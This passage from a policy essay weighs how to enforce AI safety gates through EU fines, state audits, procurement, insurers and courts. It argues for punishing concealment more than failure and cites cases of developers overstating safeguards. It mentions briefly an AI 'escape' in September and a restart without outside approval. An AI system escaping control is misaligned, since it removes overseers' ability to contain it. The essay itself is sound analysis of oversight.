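The EU has the strongest enforcement powers on paper. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, and the Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. But these powers cover only duties under the AI Act, so a developer that missed a voluntary gate would not necessarily have broken the law.

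Illinois's audits could become the most useful regular check if they include exercises, but they don't begin until 2028, about when some developers expect AI to be doing much of their research. OpenAI's blueprint calls for a national framework, similar to Illinois's SB 315, that would override state laws on the same risks. If Congress adopted one without preserving the audits, developers could lose this outside check before it started.

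Procurement is quicker because a customer can write a gate into its next contract. The customer can also suspend the gate, as the US government did with outside assessments of defence suppliers when they became expensive and assessors were scarce. Insurers have a more lasting interest in the results because they pay for some of the failures. But they have few past losses to base prices on, and much of the harm from stolen weights would fall on people other than the policyholder.

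Courts could also impose a stop. In September, Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until an outside party had approved its safeguards. Mowshowitz reports doubts about whether the case has legal merit. Even if it succeeded, the judge would need someone to write the pass condition and run the test.

### Whether penalties produce safety or imitation

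Research on government reform gives a reason to be cautious about stronger penalties for missed gates. Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews argue in *Looking Like a State* (2013) that weak organisations often copy the visible features of successful ones without learning to do the same work. They call this isomorphic mimicry, after harmless animals that avoid attack by resembling dangerous ones. A government may pass a model anti-corruption law, for example, and win approval from foreign donors while officials continue taking bribes.

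They then argue that if outsiders give the organisation a task it can't yet perform, the pressure may destroy what little ability it has. Staff who would be punished for admitting they can't do it have reason to produce better paperwork instead. In AI, a large fine for missing a gate might likewise lead to impressive safety cases and carefully rehearsed exercises, while making employees less willing to report that an alarm doesn't work.

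One argument for penalties is that organisations ignore gates without them. Six of the companies that made promises in Seoul had no framework months after the deadline, and nothing happened to them. Building a safety practice takes time and money, so managers under commercial pressure will often put it off unless they face a penalty for missing the date.

The 2026 cases give each side some support. Anthropic declared its security prototype "broadly achieved" without finishing the physical part, and OpenAI responded slowly in September even though it already had a written rule for responding to alerts. Both cases resemble the gap between form and function that Pritchett and his colleagues describe. But neither company faced a formal penalty for admitting failure, so penalties can't be the only cause. OpenAI's case may not be imitation, since a new system can fail even when its builders want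 it to work.

Developers sometimes hold back even when missing a gate carries no penalty. OpenAI paused twice and shelved a model, and Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks. No law required these steps, and they were real sacrifices. However, OpenAI's pauses followed incidents that had already harmed or alarmed outsiders, and the company might have been less patient if the only warning had been a confidential test result. These pauses are therefore weak evidence of how a developer would treat a gate that nobody else was watching.

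The best compromise is to punish concealment more severely than failure. A developer that fails a test and reports it promptly should face a delay for repairs and a new test. One that hides a result, misstates a repair or restarts without permission should also lose its existing passes and pay a fine. This gives staff a reason to expose faults but still penalizes a missed gate. Under this rule, OpenAI's September escape would have led only to a delay, but restarting in October without an outside decision would have been a violation.
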